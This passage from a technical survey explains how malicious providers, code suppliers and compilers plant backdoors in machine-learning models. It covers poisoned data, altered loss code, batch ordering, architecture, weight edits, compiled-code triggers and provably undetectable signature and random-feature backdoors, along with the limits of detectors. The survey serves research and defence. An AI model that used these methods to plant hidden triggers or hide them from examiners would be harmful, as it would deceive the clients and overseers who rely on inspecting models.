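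BadNets recommended digital signatures and working hash checks, which would stop an outsider from swapping the model file on a server or during the download. They wouldn't protect a client whose provider is malicious, because the provider would itself sign the backdoored network.

### Powers granted and powers used

Gu and colleagues give the attacker complete control of training, but their experiments use only a small part of it.

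| Power | Does the provider have it? | Where the experiments used it |
|---|---|---|
| Add examples with chosen labels | Yes | Every attack |
| Change training settings | Yes | Some of the digit attacks |
| Edit the weights by hand | Yes | The strengthened Swedish attack |
| Replace the loss or the optimiser | Yes | Nowhere |
| Choose the training randomness | Yes, by implication | Nowhere |
| Change the architecture | No | Nowhere |
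| See the client's held-out set | No | Nowhere |

They write that they "primarily" use training-set poisoning. In some of the digit attacks, they also had to change the step size and the batch size to get the training error to settle at a low value. They don't report which attacks needed this, so it's unclear how many would have worked if an honest trainer had kept the original settings.

Poisoning the data was a convenient choice even for a provider with full control of training. The provider needs weights that make the model classify ordinary digits correctly and digits with the trigger incorrectly. Working out thousands of such weights by hand would be very hard, but an ordinary optimiser finds them if the dataset contains examples of both. Other researchers have since built backdoors without any poisoned data.

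The experiments therefore show that a malicious provider can do at least this much. They say little about the most it could do.

### The same attack without control of training

If a malicious provider produces a backdoored network θ′ = A(D′; r) by running A on the poisoned dataset D′, an honest client who runs A on D′ will usually produce one too, because the optimiser works the same way whoever runs it. Anyone who can get D′ into the client's hands can therefore attempt the basic attack without controlling the training.

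Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed within months that an attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling training. They considered it less realistic to give the attacker control of both the model and the training data, as Gu and colleagues had. Their own attacker knows neither the architecture nor the training images and can only add a few bad examples to the dataset. They attacked a face-recognition network with about 600,000 training images. After they added 57 images of people wearing a particular pair of sunglasses, labelled with one target person's name, the network identified over 90% of other people wearing those sunglasses as the target.

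That is a poison fraction of about 0.01%, roughly a thousandth of the smallest fraction Gu and colleagues tried. It makes the poisoning look a little lighter than it was, because the images were spread over 1,283 people. With about 470 images each, 57 fakes would make up around a tenth of the images under an average person's name.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, adopted the BadNets attack and based their threat model on its ideas, but had the user train the classifier. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm. They added a trigger as small as a single coloured pixel to 250 CIFAR-10 images, equal to 5% of the images in one class, and mislabelled them all as that class. The trained networks misclassified close to 90% of triggered test images as intended, and were as accurate on ordinary images as networks trained on clean data.

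Data-only versions of the attack are now routine. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) follows what it calls the general BadNets framework by putting a white square in the corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, relabelling them, and training as usual. In *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) classify BadNets itself as an attack in which the adversary can only manipulate the training data.

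That label fits most of the experiments but not the threat model, and some of the results don't hold for an attacker who controls only the data. The scaled Swedish networks required direct access to the weights. The digit attacks that needed different settings might fail if an honest trainer kept the original ones. Gu and colleagues' examples also have plainly wrong labels, such as a stop sign marked as a speed limit. A client who looks through its data may notice them. A provider doesn't face this risk because nobody else looks at the data it trains on.

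*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020), co-written by two of the original BadNets researchers, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, makes the same distinction. It describes the backdoor threat model as stronger than the one in data poisoning because the attacker controls the training and the user never sees the poisoned training set. The attacker still plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data, as in the 2017 threat model.

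The attack works in both settings, but at least one defence works only when the client holds the data that the network learned from. Tran and colleagues propose training a network on the suspect data and examining how it represents the images internally. Among images with the same label, the poisoned ones tend to be outliers, so the client can delete the outliers and retrain. This removed the backdoor in many of their tests. But in the 2019 version of their paper, Gu and colleagues point out that a client who outsources training doesn't have the backdoored examples. A bank that sent clean records to a malicious provider could run the check on its own copy and find nothing wrong, because the poisoned records would exist only on the provider's machines.

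## Attacks that leave the dataset untouched

A dishonest provider can train on exactly the loans the bank sent and still deliver a backdoored classifier. It can change the code that computes the loss, the order in which it feeds loans to the optimiser, the architecture, the finished weights, or the compiler that turns the model into a runnable program. An outsider who supplies one piece of software and never sees the bank's data can also carry out some of these attacks. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) argue in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that researchers had underestimated malicious trainers by assuming that they would always plant backdoors through poisoning.

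### The loss computation

Anyone who can change the code that computes the loss can change what the model learns. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studies an attacker who inserts malicious loss code into a library that other people use for training. The paper calls the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker needs only a rough idea of the task, the kind of data and the likely architectures.

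For each batch, the malicious code computes the ordinary loss, ℓ_main. It also copies some of the inputs, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's label, and computes a second loss, ℓ_backdoor. It then passes a mixture of the two to the optimiser:

ℓ = α₀ℓ_main + α₁ℓ_backdoor

The triggered copies exist only briefly in the computer's memory. The stored dataset, the optimiser and the architecture stay as they were.

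If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model performs its main task badly. A malicious provider could try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker can't see the results. The code therefore sets the weights during training. It computes the gradient of each loss and picks the values of α₀ and α₁, adding up to one, that make the combined gradient as small as possible. This tends to give less weight to the loss with the larger gradient, so neither task dominates training.

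Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's accuracy was 65.3% with or without the backdoor, and it labelled 99% of images containing a nine-pixel pattern as "hen". They also backdoored a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. Its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3%, and it gave a positive rating to 98% of reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood. In this case the attacker doesn't need to control the inputs, because any critic who mentions the name activates the backdoor.

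A client who looks through the dataset finds nothing wrong, and it contains no poisoned examples for the outlier check by Tran and colleagues to detect. Comparing the model with a second one trained on trusted data doesn't help if the same library trains both. Another defence limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise, so a few unusual examples can't have much influence. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tests, this stopped an attack that poisoned 1% of the data, but the blind attack still succeeded 99% of the time because it adds the backdoor loss to every batch.

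Reading the code can reveal the attack, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automatic tests in three popular libraries checked only the shape of the loss (the dimensions of the output), not its value. Because the backdoor loss requires extra passes through the model, they propose recording the sequence of operations used to compute the loss at every training step and comparing it with a signed, trusted version. This could protect a client who trains the model themselves with someone else's library, but a malicious provider could run the trusted code and still deliver a different model.

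*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, rates code poisoning as the backdoor attack with the widest range of victims, because many projects rely on the same low-level code.

### Training code that leaks the data

Suppose the bank won't send its loan records to anyone, so it buys training code from Snoogle and runs it offline on its own computers. Snoogle still controls the learning algorithm, although this isn't delegated training because the bank runs the code itself. The bank supplies clean data to an attacker's code, the reverse of the usual poisoning set-up.

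*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that training code supplied by an attacker can hide the training data inside the model. The attacker sees neither the data nor the training run, and the code can't send any messages. Only the finished model leaves the secure environment, and only if the client accepts it. The client checks that the model is accurate on held-out data and not much more accurate on the training data. To recover the hidden data, the attacker then obtains the weights or queries the model.

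An attacker who can get the model's weights can hide the training data in them. The models store each weight as a 32-bit number, which is far more precise than a classifier needs. The training code trains the model normally, then overwrites the least significant bits of the weights with a compressed copy of the training data. One model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic had 2.6 million weights with room for 22 hidden bits in each, or about 57 million bits in total, enough for 70% of the training documents. Its accuracy was 80.60%, compared with 80.58% for an honestly trained model.

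A client could probably destroy this copy without hurting accuracy by rounding the weights, since the overwritten bits didn't matter for accuracy. Rounding wouldn't help against another version, in which an extra term in the loss pushes the signs of the weights into a pattern that encodes the data. Someone reading the code could mistake this term for a regulariser, a common addition to the loss that discourages overly complicated models.

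If the attacker can only query the model, the code adds made-up inputs to the training set and encodes the real data in their labels, one bit at a time. The attacker knows how the code generates these inputs, so once the client deploys the model, they can generate the inputs again, submit them and read the data from the labels the model returns.

Song and colleagues did this with a network that classifies photographs of faces by gender and returns only one of two labels. They stored each face as a 50 by 50 greyscale image with four bits per pixel, so recovering one face took 10,000 queries. Recovering 17 recognisable faces from the training set required 170,000 made-up images, about three times the number of real ones, and lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 96.9%. A client might notice that training took roughly four times as long as it should. If it inspected the enlarged training set, it would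 see strange images, but its own photographs would look fine. Adding altered copies of images is normal practice, so the extra step in the code wouldn't necessarily seem suspicious.

This attack leaks data instead of causing wrong answers. Snoogle's model could be right about every applicant and still reveal their incomes, and a detector that looks for inputs that flip the model's decisions isn't designed to find such a leak. The attack is pointless for a provider that already has the data. It threatens clients who keep their data private, including those who use a marketplace where a trusted operator runs training code written by strangers. Withholding the data from a malicious provider is sensible, but it doesn't protect a client who runs that provider's code and then releases the model.

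### The order of the batches

An attacker can also influence a model by choosing when the optimiser processes each example. For example, a bank's model might have a single weight, w, which is its score for seasonal workers. The bank lends to them if w is positive. The bank has four records of seasonal workers, two who repaid (label +1) and two who defaulted (label −1). The loss on a record with label y is ½(w − y)², so the gradient is w − y. With a step size of ½, each record moves w halfway to that record's label. Training starts at w = 0 and uses each record once.

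| Order of the records | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, repaid, defaulted, defaulted | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.125 | −0.5625 | Refuse |
| Defaulted, defaulted, repaid, repaid | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.125 | 0.5625 | Approve |

The same four correct records lead to opposite decisions. The later records count for more because each step partly undoes the earlier ones. Real step sizes are usually much smaller, and with a step size of 0.01 the final scores would be only −0.0004 and 0.0004.

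Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general formula. After one pass through N batches with step size η, the weights are approximately

θ₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ

Here θ₁ is the starting weights, gⱼ is the gradient for batch j at those weights, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches. Each pair of batches contributes a term with a factor of η², so each term is small, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of batches. In the seasonal-worker example, the starting gradients are −1, −1, 1 and 1, which sum to zero, so the final score depends entirely on the order.

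Shumailov and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the software or hardware that feeds data to the model, such as a storage system. The attacker doesn't need to know the data in advance or see the model. During the first pass through the dataset, the malicious code uses the data to train its own small stand-in model. It then ranks the examples by how badly the stand-in does on them and uses the ranking to choose a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest.

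Rearranging whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, but had almost no effect on a model that classified news articles. Regrouping the individual images into new batches reduced the image models to roughly random guessing. Inspecting the dataset would reveal nothing wrong, but the client's acceptance test would probably detect the loss of accuracy.

A backdoor is harder to plant this way. The attacker works out how a batch of triggered images would change the weights, then looks for a batch of real, correctly labelled images that would change them in nearly the same way. When the attacker could see the model, as a provider can, the best version of the attack made the model choose the attacker's class for 91% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% after normal training. Attackers who couldn't see the model succeeded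 49% to 68% of the time, depending on the batch size.

Those figures are for a flag-like pattern spread over the whole image. With a trigger made of nine white lines, the attack worked at most 34% of the time, even when the attacker could see the model. An unattacked model chose the same class about 11% of the time by chance. Ordinary poisoning worked more than 99% of the time, so a provider that can add triggered images has little reason to use this method unless it expects someone to check the data.

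Besides changing the order, the backdoor attack uses some images repeatedly and may leave others out, so a trustworthy log of the examples in each batch could expose it. The same log wouldn't expose sabotage that uses every image exactly once per pass, unless the client had also fixed the order in advance. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness used to select batches came from.

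### The architecture

Gu and colleagues assumed that a provider couldn't change the architecture because the client had specified it, but many clients copy their architectures from public code. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built a backdoor for this situation. It is part of the architecture, so it survives even if the client retrains the model from scratch.

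One attack adds a connection that runs from the input image directly to a late layer of the network. The connection computes a fixed function that is close to zero for most images but very large if the image contains a small black-and-white checkerboard. The large value overwhelms what the rest of the network has computed. The optimiser can't remove the connection because it has no weights to adjust. Training might adjust the other weights to cancel it out, but only if ordinary training images often activated it, so the attacker needs a trigger that rarely occurs by chance.

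To test the architectural backdoor, the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, then retrained it as a careful client might, replacing every weight with a random number and using clean photographs of 12 celebrities. As expected, this removed a BadNets backdoor and a handcrafted one. The architectural backdoor remained, and the network identified the person in any photograph with the checkerboard as Will Smith.

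The attacker couldn't have chosen Will Smith as the output, because the class depends on weights that the attacker never sees. This version of the attack can therefore cause mistakes, but without control over which class the model outputs. It also slightly lowers accuracy on clean images. In the CIFAR-10 test, in which the client used the attacker's weights directly, that accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.4% for a normal network. Adding the checkerboard reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing.

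Checking the data and the weights misses this backdoor, but checking the architecture can reveal it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any design with a direct path from the input to the output, though a human reviewer may miss such a path. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added piece of network. In the same study, an architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after clean retraining on ImageNet, compared with less than 2% for a BadNets backdoor.

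A client may not notice a changed architecture. A client with its own exact specification can use a program to compare it with the architecture of the delivered model, but one that sent only a task or copied a public design has no such specification to compare against.

Architectural attacks can also leak information. Childress and colleagues describe work by Küchler and colleagues on models that process several users' inputs in the same batch. A malicious architecture can let one user of such a model read or change another user's output.

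A commercial scanner called Guardian has examined about 4.5 million model versions on Hugging Face, a large public repository, and flagged some because their structures resemble architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues treat these as suspected backdoors because nobody has publicly shown that the hidden branches can be activated.

### The weights

A provider can also train the model honestly and edit the weights afterwards. Gu and colleagues used hand edits to strengthen a backdoor that the network had learned from poisoned data. Hong and colleagues later built the whole backdoor by editing the weights.

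A trained network usually contains many neurons that hardly affect its answers. The attacker finds some of these, changes their weights so that they respond strongly to the trigger, and connects them to the class the attacker wants. This doesn't require the training data, only 50 to 250 similar examples to test the edits on. The edits took a few minutes for small networks and about an hour for a large one. Across four image datasets, at least 96% of triggered images ended up in the attacker's class, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points.

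Defences that clean the data or limit the influence of poisoned examples during training are irrelevant, because they act before the attack. The client can still examine the delivered weights. Neural Cleanse, a detector, searches for a small patch that makes the model assign every image to the same class. Hong and colleagues reduced its detection rate to 10% or less by making the trigger larger than 12 by 12 pixels, which is a big patch on an image of a handwritten digit. They also tested a defence that removes inactive parts of the network, but at least 81% of triggered images still produced the attacker's class. The handcrafted backdoors were more resistant than ordinary poisoned ones on photographs of house numbers, but less resistant on CIFAR-10.

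The evidence on whether further training removes these backdoors is mixed. Hong and colleagues trained their edited networks for five more passes through clean data, and the attack's success rate fell by at most about 11 percentage points. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that a handcrafted backdoor disappeared after a single pass. The results may differ because Bober-Irizar and colleagues were adapting a network from German to Belgian traffic signs, whereas Hong and colleagues kept the original task. If so, a client who adapts a model to a new task is safer than one who briefly continues training it on the original task.

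*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) extended weight editing to more modern image classifiers, including a Vision Transformer. A network that can tell two classes apart must represent them differently internally, and the attacker can exploit the direction of that difference. The attack amplifies this direction in a single layer, then finds a change to the input that pushes an image along it and into the wrong class. The provider adds the layer before training and merges it into the output layer afterwards, so the client receives the architecture it expects.

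Eggen and colleagues tried five defences, and none removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture but don't prove that nobody can feasibly tell the edited weights from normal ones. Hong and colleagues doubt that any automatic tool can reliably find backdoors in arbitrary weights, just as no tool can find every backdoor in ordinary software. They suggest asking the provider to prove how it trained the network.

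### The compiler

Such a proof wouldn't cover what happens to the model next. Before a model runs on a phone or another device, a compiler often translates it into machine code. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) puts a backdoor in this step. The attacker controls the compiler and doesn't need to see the dataset or the training run. The client can end up running a backdoored program even if the data and architecture are clean, the provider is honest and the weights are correct.

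The malicious compiler adds a small routine that checks each input for the trigger and replaces the model's answer when the trigger is present. On inputs without the trigger, the program gives exactly the same answers as before. In the tests, the attack worked every time and did not reduce accuracy.

The compiler can recognise a complicated trigger without teaching it to a network. For text, Clifford and colleagues used the spacing between seven occurrences of the word "and", with up to nine possible gaps each time, which gives 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns. The one they chose doesn't appear in Wikipedia. An examiner who knew the scheme could perhaps try them all, but the image trigger has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to search. A client who compares the original model with the compiled program on test inputs would almost certainly see no difference.

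Most backdoor defences look for problems in the training data, the weights or the architecture, so they miss this attack. Inspecting the machine code might work, but it is difficult. In one compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program with tens of thousands of lines. Adding a little random noise to each input and checking whether the answer changes could expose the image trigger, but this means running the model twice, and the attacker could design a trigger that withstands the noise. Clifford and colleagues conclude that users of safety-critical models should avoid precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they can't verify.

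Tools that convert models between file formats pose a similar risk. Childress and colleagues report that scans have found dormant branches in models whose architectures were clean until a tampered tool exported them.

### Access required and checks passed

A client with clean data can look through its training set and test the delivered model on held-out examples. None of the attacks show up in the training set, and most also pass or nearly pass the held-out test.

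| Channel | Access the attacker needs | Clean-data check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss computation | Can change the loss code; needn't see the data, the training run or the model | Both; ImageNet accuracy was 65.3% with and without the backdoor |
| Training code that leaks data | Supplies the code, then gets the weights or sends queries; needn't see the data beforehand | Both; accuracy was almost unchanged for the newsgroup model and fell by 0.5 points for the face model |
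| Batch order, for sabotage | Controls how data reaches the model; needn't see the model | Dataset inspection only; accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 11 points or more |
| Batch selection, for a backdoor | Controls how data reaches the model; works better with a view of the model | Both; accuracy fell by about 1 point in the most successful attack |
| Architecture | Supplies the model's design; needn't see the client's data or final weights | Both, with a drop of about 1 point on CIFAR-10 |
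| Weights | Can edit the trained model and has some similar examples; needn't see the training data | Both if the client tolerates a drop of up to about 3 points |
| Compiler | Controls the compiler; needn't see the data or the training run | Both; accuracy didn't change |

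## Backdoors that a provider can plant undetectably

Hong et al. and Eggen et al. tested their edited networks against particular detectors, and neither paper rules out that a better detector could catch the backdoors. Goldwasser et al. proved that some backdoors get past every efficient detector, including those not yet invented. To prove this, they first had to define "undetectable".

### The definition

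The definition starts from an agreed training procedure, Train, which takes data and returns a classifier h. For the bank, h answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). A backdoor for Train is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the place of Train and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret, the backdoor key. Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

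h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), with x′ at most a distance γ from x

Snoogle would run Backdoor once and Activate for each customer of its profile-cleaning service. Both must be efficient, meaning here that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

An examiner receives one classifier, made by either Train or Backdoor, and has to guess which algorithm made it. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient examiner guesses Backdoor almost equally often in the two cases. The difference must be negligible in the cryptographic sense, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key) grows.

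A backdoor is black-box undetectable if efficient examiners who can only query the classifier can't distinguish it from an honestly trained one, and white-box undetectable if this holds even for examiners who see every weight and connection. The bank's acceptance test is itself an efficient examiner, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably lower accuracy. Undetectability also depends on Train, the honest training algorithm, because a classifier that is indistinguishable from networks of one kind would be easy to detect if the bank had ordered another kind.

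Non-replicability is a separate property that matters to Snoogle's business, because it concerns whether a customer who has bought some triggered applications can learn to make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues compare an outsider who has the model and can request triggered inputs with one who has only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first is at most negligibly better than the second at finding a new pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. They use a comparison because many honest classifiers already have adversarial examples, inputs that a small change pushes into the wrong class, so no backdoor could guarantee that outsiders never find one.

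### A signature check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor. The provider divides each input's features into n groups and picks a secret pattern of n bits. A small routine beside the classifier checks whether the number of non-negative features in each group is odd or even, and takes over if all n results match the pattern. An input matches by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Someone who knows the pattern can match it by flipping the signs of at most n features, and can choose the classifier's output by flipping at most one more. But an examiner who opens the network can read the pattern, and a customer who sees enough triggered inputs can work it out, so either could then use the backdoor.

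Digital signatures solve the copying problem. A signature scheme has a secret signing key, used to sign any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Someone without the signing key cannot feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The backdoored classifier reads each application as three parts: a signature σ, one bit y that encodes the desired answer, and everything else, w. It then computes

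h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

For a paying customer, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs the application and writes the signature into its least significant digits. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of the signature. Common signatures are several hundred bits long, so the application must have room for them. A form with five short fields would probably be too small, but an image or a long financial record would be large enough.

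The two classifiers differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding a difference requires forging a signature. This black-box result is why the bank's query tests fail. The proof also covers an examiner who reads all of h̃, who would find only the verification key and still couldn't produce an input that activates the backdoor. The attack works on any classifier, and Snoogle doesn't need the training data. The attack is also non-replicable, because a signature for one application doesn't work for another.

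The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

The weakness is that a white-box examiner can see the checking routine, though not use it. A client who specified the architecture, as in the BadNets threat model, could notice the extra neurons. Goldwasser and colleagues show that one signature check fits into a four-layer network, so adding it need not make a deep classifier deeper. They expect the check to look fairly natural but can't prove that it would escape notice.

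The result also limits what a bank can learn by testing for robustness. Suppose the bank orders a classifier trained with a method that guarantees small changes to an application never flip the decision. Snoogle can add the signature check to that classifier. Every application then has a slightly altered version that gets the opposite decision, but no efficient test that relies on queries can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the robust one.

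### Changing only the random numbers

To hide from a white-box examiner, the backdoor has to sit in weights that look exactly as they should. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, which the method fills with random numbers and never trains. Each hidden unit, or feature, computes

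φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a list of random weights drawn from a normal distribution, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the inputs, and bᵢ is a random shift between 0 and 1. Training then chooses one output weight wᵢ per feature, and the classifier answers with the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x).

In the earlier notation, Snoogle tampers only with r and leaves D and A unchanged. It picks a secret key, then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. It runs the rest of the training honestly. To activate the backdoor, it adds the key to the input.

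A cosine repeats after a full turn and changes sign after half a turn. Adding the key to the input shifts the angle inside each feature's cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half, so every feature changes sign. In a made-up example, the network has two inputs and three features, the shifts bᵢ are zero, the key is (2, −1) and the input x is (0.3, 0.2).

| gᵢ | ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ | Feature at x | Feature at x + key | Output weight |
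|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 1.0) | 0.5 | −0.891 | 0.891 | 1 |
| (0.4, −0.7) | 1.5 | 0.992 | −0.992 | 0.5 |
| (−1.1, 0.3) | −2.5 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |

The weighted total changes from −0.520 to 0.520, which turns a refusal into an approval. Any other output weights would also have produced a flip, because every term changes sign. Snoogle can therefore let an honest algorithm choose the output weights, even one designed to resist adversarial examples. The proof does require a total that is not too close to zero, because the products are only approximately half-integers.

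The key in this example is much larger than the input. For any whole number c, the theorem gives a key that changes d^(1/c) of the d inputs and has length 2d^(1/(2c)). With 10,000 inputs and c = 2, the key changes 100 inputs by about 2 each and has length 20. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this length with the distance to adversarial examples that occur without a backdoor, which they put at about √d, or 100 here.

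### Why the weights look normal

Each list gᵢ has to look like ordinary random numbers. The lists fall into thin, evenly spaced bands along the direction of the key, so researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In every direction at right angles to the key, the lists follow the usual bell curve. If there were only two inputs, anyone could plot the lists and see the bands, but with thousands, an examiner doesn't know which direction to look along, and almost every direction looks normal.

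The claim that no clever method finds the direction rests on an assumption called Continuous Learning With Errors, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. It concerns a puzzle. An examiner receives many random vectors y, each with a number z between 0 and 1. Either the numbers are random as well, or someone computed them as

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, γ is a scaling factor, e is a little random noise, and "mod 1" discards everything before the decimal point. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell which. Keeping only the vectors with z near ½ gives the pancakes.

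The puzzle matters because it is connected to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest steps between a lattice's points appears to be very hard when the lattice is described awkwardly, and cryptographers rely on this difficulty for codes meant to resist quantum computers. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solution to the puzzle would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest steps in any lattice.

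Undetectability then follows because Train and Backdoor do exactly the same things once the lists gᵢ exist. Someone with lists of unknown origin could finish the training, run a detector on the network, and learn from its output whether the lists were pancakes. A working detector would therefore solve the lattice problem. The same argument rules out the outlier check by Tran and colleagues, and any efficient refinement of it, as a way to detect the backdoor.

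The proof holds even if the examiner has the training data and the random numbers, r. Asking Snoogle to disclose r would not help the bank, because the numbers look normal even if Snoogle planted a backdoor. The bank would need assurance about how Snoogle generated them.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested whether someone could build this backdoor using only NumPy and SciPy, two standard Python libraries. Their first method draws random lists and keeps those whose z is within a tolerance τ of ½. It keeps a fraction of about 2τ, so a tolerance of 0.01 rejects 98% of the draws. Their second method samples the bands directly from a formula, which matched the theoretical density to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The finished network contains no code that checks for a trigger.

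Collins and colleagues ran statistical tests on the networks' weights and behaviour and found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. This supports the view that the attack is easy to program. It is weaker evidence that the attack is undetectable, because a few standard tests could miss a difference that a better test might find, and they did not attempt to reproduce the lattice argument.

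### The ReLU version and its different assumption

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second white-box backdoor, for random networks with ReLU features. Each feature equals the inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network averages its features and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. Training sets only the threshold.

Here Snoogle gives the lists gᵢ extra variance, 1 + θ instead of 1, along a secret direction s with few non-zero entries. Adding λs to an input makes the weighted sums vary more. Because the features discard negative values, this variation raises their average and can push it over the threshold. The attack can only turn refusals into approvals.

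The extra power from the key can be small. For an input of length 1 at right angles to s, with θ = 1 and λ = 2, using the key raises the standard deviation of the weighted sums from 1 to 3, and the average feature from about 0.40 to 1.20. An outsider can raise the average to about 0.89 by adding a vector of length 2 in almost any other direction at right angles to the input. If the threshold is near 0.40, both attacks succeed.

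The hidden variance can't be detected efficiently if a problem called sparse PCA is hard. That hardness follows from the planted clique conjecture and doesn't depend on assumptions about lattices. The conjecture concerns a random network of n people, where each pair are friends with probability ½, and someone may have secretly made k people all friends with one another. When k is much smaller than √n, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether this has happened, and the conjecture is that none exists.

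Later papers sometimes mix up the two constructions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the white-box result for random Fourier features to sparse PCA as well. The difference affects the strength of the guarantee. Both that paper and Eggen and colleagues point out that sparse PCA only makes an examiner's advantage shrink towards zero, possibly slowly, whereas the original definition requires it to be negligible.

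### What the key is worth

Both white-box backdoors are easy to copy. The triggered input is the original plus the key (or a multiple of it), so a customer who subtracts their original application from the triggered one can use the difference to clean everyone else's profile for free. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

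The networks also differ from most of those in use. They have one hidden layer, whose weights stay at their random starting values, whereas in practice an optimiser would adjust them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept for this reason. The backdoor also has a practical limit, because its key is a list of fractional changes and the altered input still has to make sense. An applicant can't easily submit a form with an age of 34.7 or add 1.3 to a postcode.

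Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more damaging objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They say that in the lattice-based construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues never compared the key holder with such an outsider.

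The objection doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, but it removes much of the reason to plant the backdoor. An efficient search that succeeded on backdoored networks and failed on honest ones would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out, so any efficient search that works on backdoored networks must also work on honestly trained random Fourier networks. A competent outsider could therefore offer the same service as Snoogle, whether or not Snoogle had tampered with the network. The signature backdoor doesn't have this problem when the underlying classifier is robust.

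### Hiding from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that gives the holder of its key an advantage and stays hidden even from examiners with unlimited computing power. They measure how well it is hidden by total variation distance, which is the largest difference any test can achieve between the rates at which it flags backdoored and honest models. If the distance is 0.01, no test can flag backdoored models more than one percentage point more often than honest ones.

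Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the n inputs by a fixed table of normal random numbers and produces a smaller number, m, of outputs. Training never changes it.
- The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

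This backdoor does the opposite of the earlier ones, letting the key holder change an input a lot while barely changing the output. Suppose one row of the table contains the weights 0.8, −1.1, 0.5 and 1.4, and the key is (1, −1, −1, −1). Adding the key changes the weighted sum by 0.8 + 1.1 − 0.5 − 1.4 = 0, so the output of the first layer stays the same, and so do the outputs of the later layers. Anyone could find this four-input key by trying all 16 combinations of signs, but nobody knows an efficient way to find a key when there are hundreds of inputs and many rows that all have to balance at once.

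The provider first picks the key, flipping a coin for each sign. It then draws each row from the normal distribution, conditioned on the row's weighted sum with the key being tiny. The resulting table isn't exactly normal, because tables whose rows all have tiny weighted sums with many different keys come up more often than they should. Most of the proof shows that the number of such keys varies little from table to table. This makes the total variation distance from the normal distribution about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms.

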